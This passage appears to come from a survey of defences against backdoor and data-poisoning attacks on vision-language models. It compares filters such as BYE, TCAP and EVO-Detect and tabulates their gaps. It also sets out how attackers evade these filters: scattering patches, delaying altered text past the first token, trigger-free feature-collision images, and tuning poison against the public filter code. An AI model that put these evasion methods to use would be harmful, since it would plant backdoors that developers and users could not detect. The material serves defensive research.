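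Here $h$ is the output of the adapter and $e$ is the word embeddings. $A$ flips the image or shifts its colours, and $A'$ drops words from the instruction or replaces them with synonyms. The term penalises the model for processing the altered copy differently. Xun and colleagues reason that ordinary content survives such changes, while a trigger stops working if its position, colour or wording changes slightly. They also suppress adapter channels that respond unusually strongly, because they found such responses in poisoned models.

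They tested the method on Otter-MPT-1B, a small VLM, against seven backdoor attacks with up to 5% of the data poisoned. They report that the attacks' success rates fell to nearly zero and that the method added less than 15% training overhead.

It isn't obvious why the consistency term should remove a backdoor. A model can satisfy it by ignoring the trigger, but also by responding to flipped and recoloured versions of the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to set off. Suppressing the channels may therefore be part of why the backdoor is removed. Flipping also has a drawback, because it mirrors text and swaps left and right, and the term teaches the adapter to treat the original and flipped images alike.

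*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a related method that alters blocks of the image. The method targets lower poison rates, where a training batch contains at most one poisoned example.

### Older defences against CBV

Guo and colleagues tested CBV, their clean-label backdoor, against four defences from image classification and earlier multimodal models. These defences repair the finished model, try to reconstruct its trigger, or check inputs for the trigger. None of them searches the training data for poison as BYE does.

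According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), fine-pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, because a backdoor can hide in them, and then fine-tunes the model. In Guo and colleagues' test, removing up to 10% of the neurons did not affect the attack, and ordinary performance had begun to fall by that point. However, they describe fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights. If they chose neurons that way in the test, the result is little evidence about the original method.

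TIJO searches for an image pattern and a piece of text that together set off the backdoor. It detected about 30% of CBV's backdoors. Guo and colleagues attribute the missed detections to CBV's trigger, a complex pattern over the whole image that is harder to reconstruct than a patch.

STRIP, which blends images as the STRIP-P filter does, did not detect CBV's images because the answers they produced varied about as much as those for clean images. Neural Cleanse also found nothing unusual. It was designed for classifiers and looks for a class that a suspiciously small pattern can make the model predict, but a model that writes sentences has no fixed list of classes to search.

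### Poisons without a trigger

The papers that introduce or re-run BYE, TCAP and EVO-Detect report no tests on trigger-free, feature-collided images such as Shadowcast's. The table lists the tests they do report. Robust instruction tuning has the same gap, since it targets only attacks with triggers.

| | BYE | TCAP | EVO-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | yes | yes | yes |
| Pattern over the whole image | only in re-runs, where it mostly failed | yes | yes |
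| Text trigger | only in re-runs, where it mostly failed | yes | yes |
| Image and text trigger together | only in a re-run, where it mostly failed | only in a re-run, where it mostly failed | yes |
| Clean-label backdoor such as CBV | no | no | no |
| Poison without a trigger | no | no | no |
| Attacker who knows the filter | several patches | no | delayed response |
| Robot demonstrations | no | no | no |

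All three filters would probably miss such poisons. When the lemon photograph with a lime's features is paired with the response "This is a lemon," the model attends to the fruit to name it, as it does with a clean picture. There is no patch for its attention to collapse onto and no trigger for it to favour over the system text. Removing the image changes the answer, as it should. The example teaches the model to associate a lime's features with the word "lemon", and none of the filters checks whether the features match the word.

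Before training on the example, a model would give "lime" a high probability and "lemon" a low one, so a developer could measure each response's loss under the original weights and inspect the examples with the highest loss. As with a CLIP score, the poison should be easier to find when the image's features match a lime's more closely, and a partial match might not stand out. Clean examples that teach the model something new also have a high loss. This method would need testing on Shadowcast's images.

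Attackers who use triggers can also adapt to the filters. Rong and colleagues scattered several patches over each image so that the model's attention would not concentrate on one. BYE still found 88.6% of the poisons, although its precision fell to 78.8%. After filtering, the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time.

An attacker could evade BYE and TCAP more simply by leaving the start of the answer unchanged. Both examine only the first token, and both papers used an attack that replaces the whole response. If the attacker instead appends a sentence to a normal caption, or changes one noun in it, there is little reason to expect the model to process the first token differently. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of evasion on their own filter, EVO-Detect, by delaying the attacker's text by seven tokens, with a trigger in both image and text. The filter's F1 fell to 44.0, and the attack succeeded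 43.3% of the time. Following twelve tokens instead of five reduced the attack's success rate to 3.3%, but the attacker could respond with a longer delay.

None of these attackers optimised a trigger against the filter's own score. The code for all three filters is public, so an attacker could poison a surrogate model, run the filter, and submit only the kinds of examples that pass. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports that, in CLIP-type training, its poisoned image-text pairs evaded several data filters better than those of other attacks.

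Robot data would require different filters. BYE looks for concentrated attention, but a robot that has to pick up a cup should concentrate its attention on the cup, so BYE would also flag good demonstrations. EVO-Detect compares next-token probabilities, which OpenVLA produces but flow-matching models such as π0 don't. A filter would also have to combine hundreds of steps into one decision about each demonstration, and with only five poisoned demonstrations in 500, it would have very few outliers to compare.
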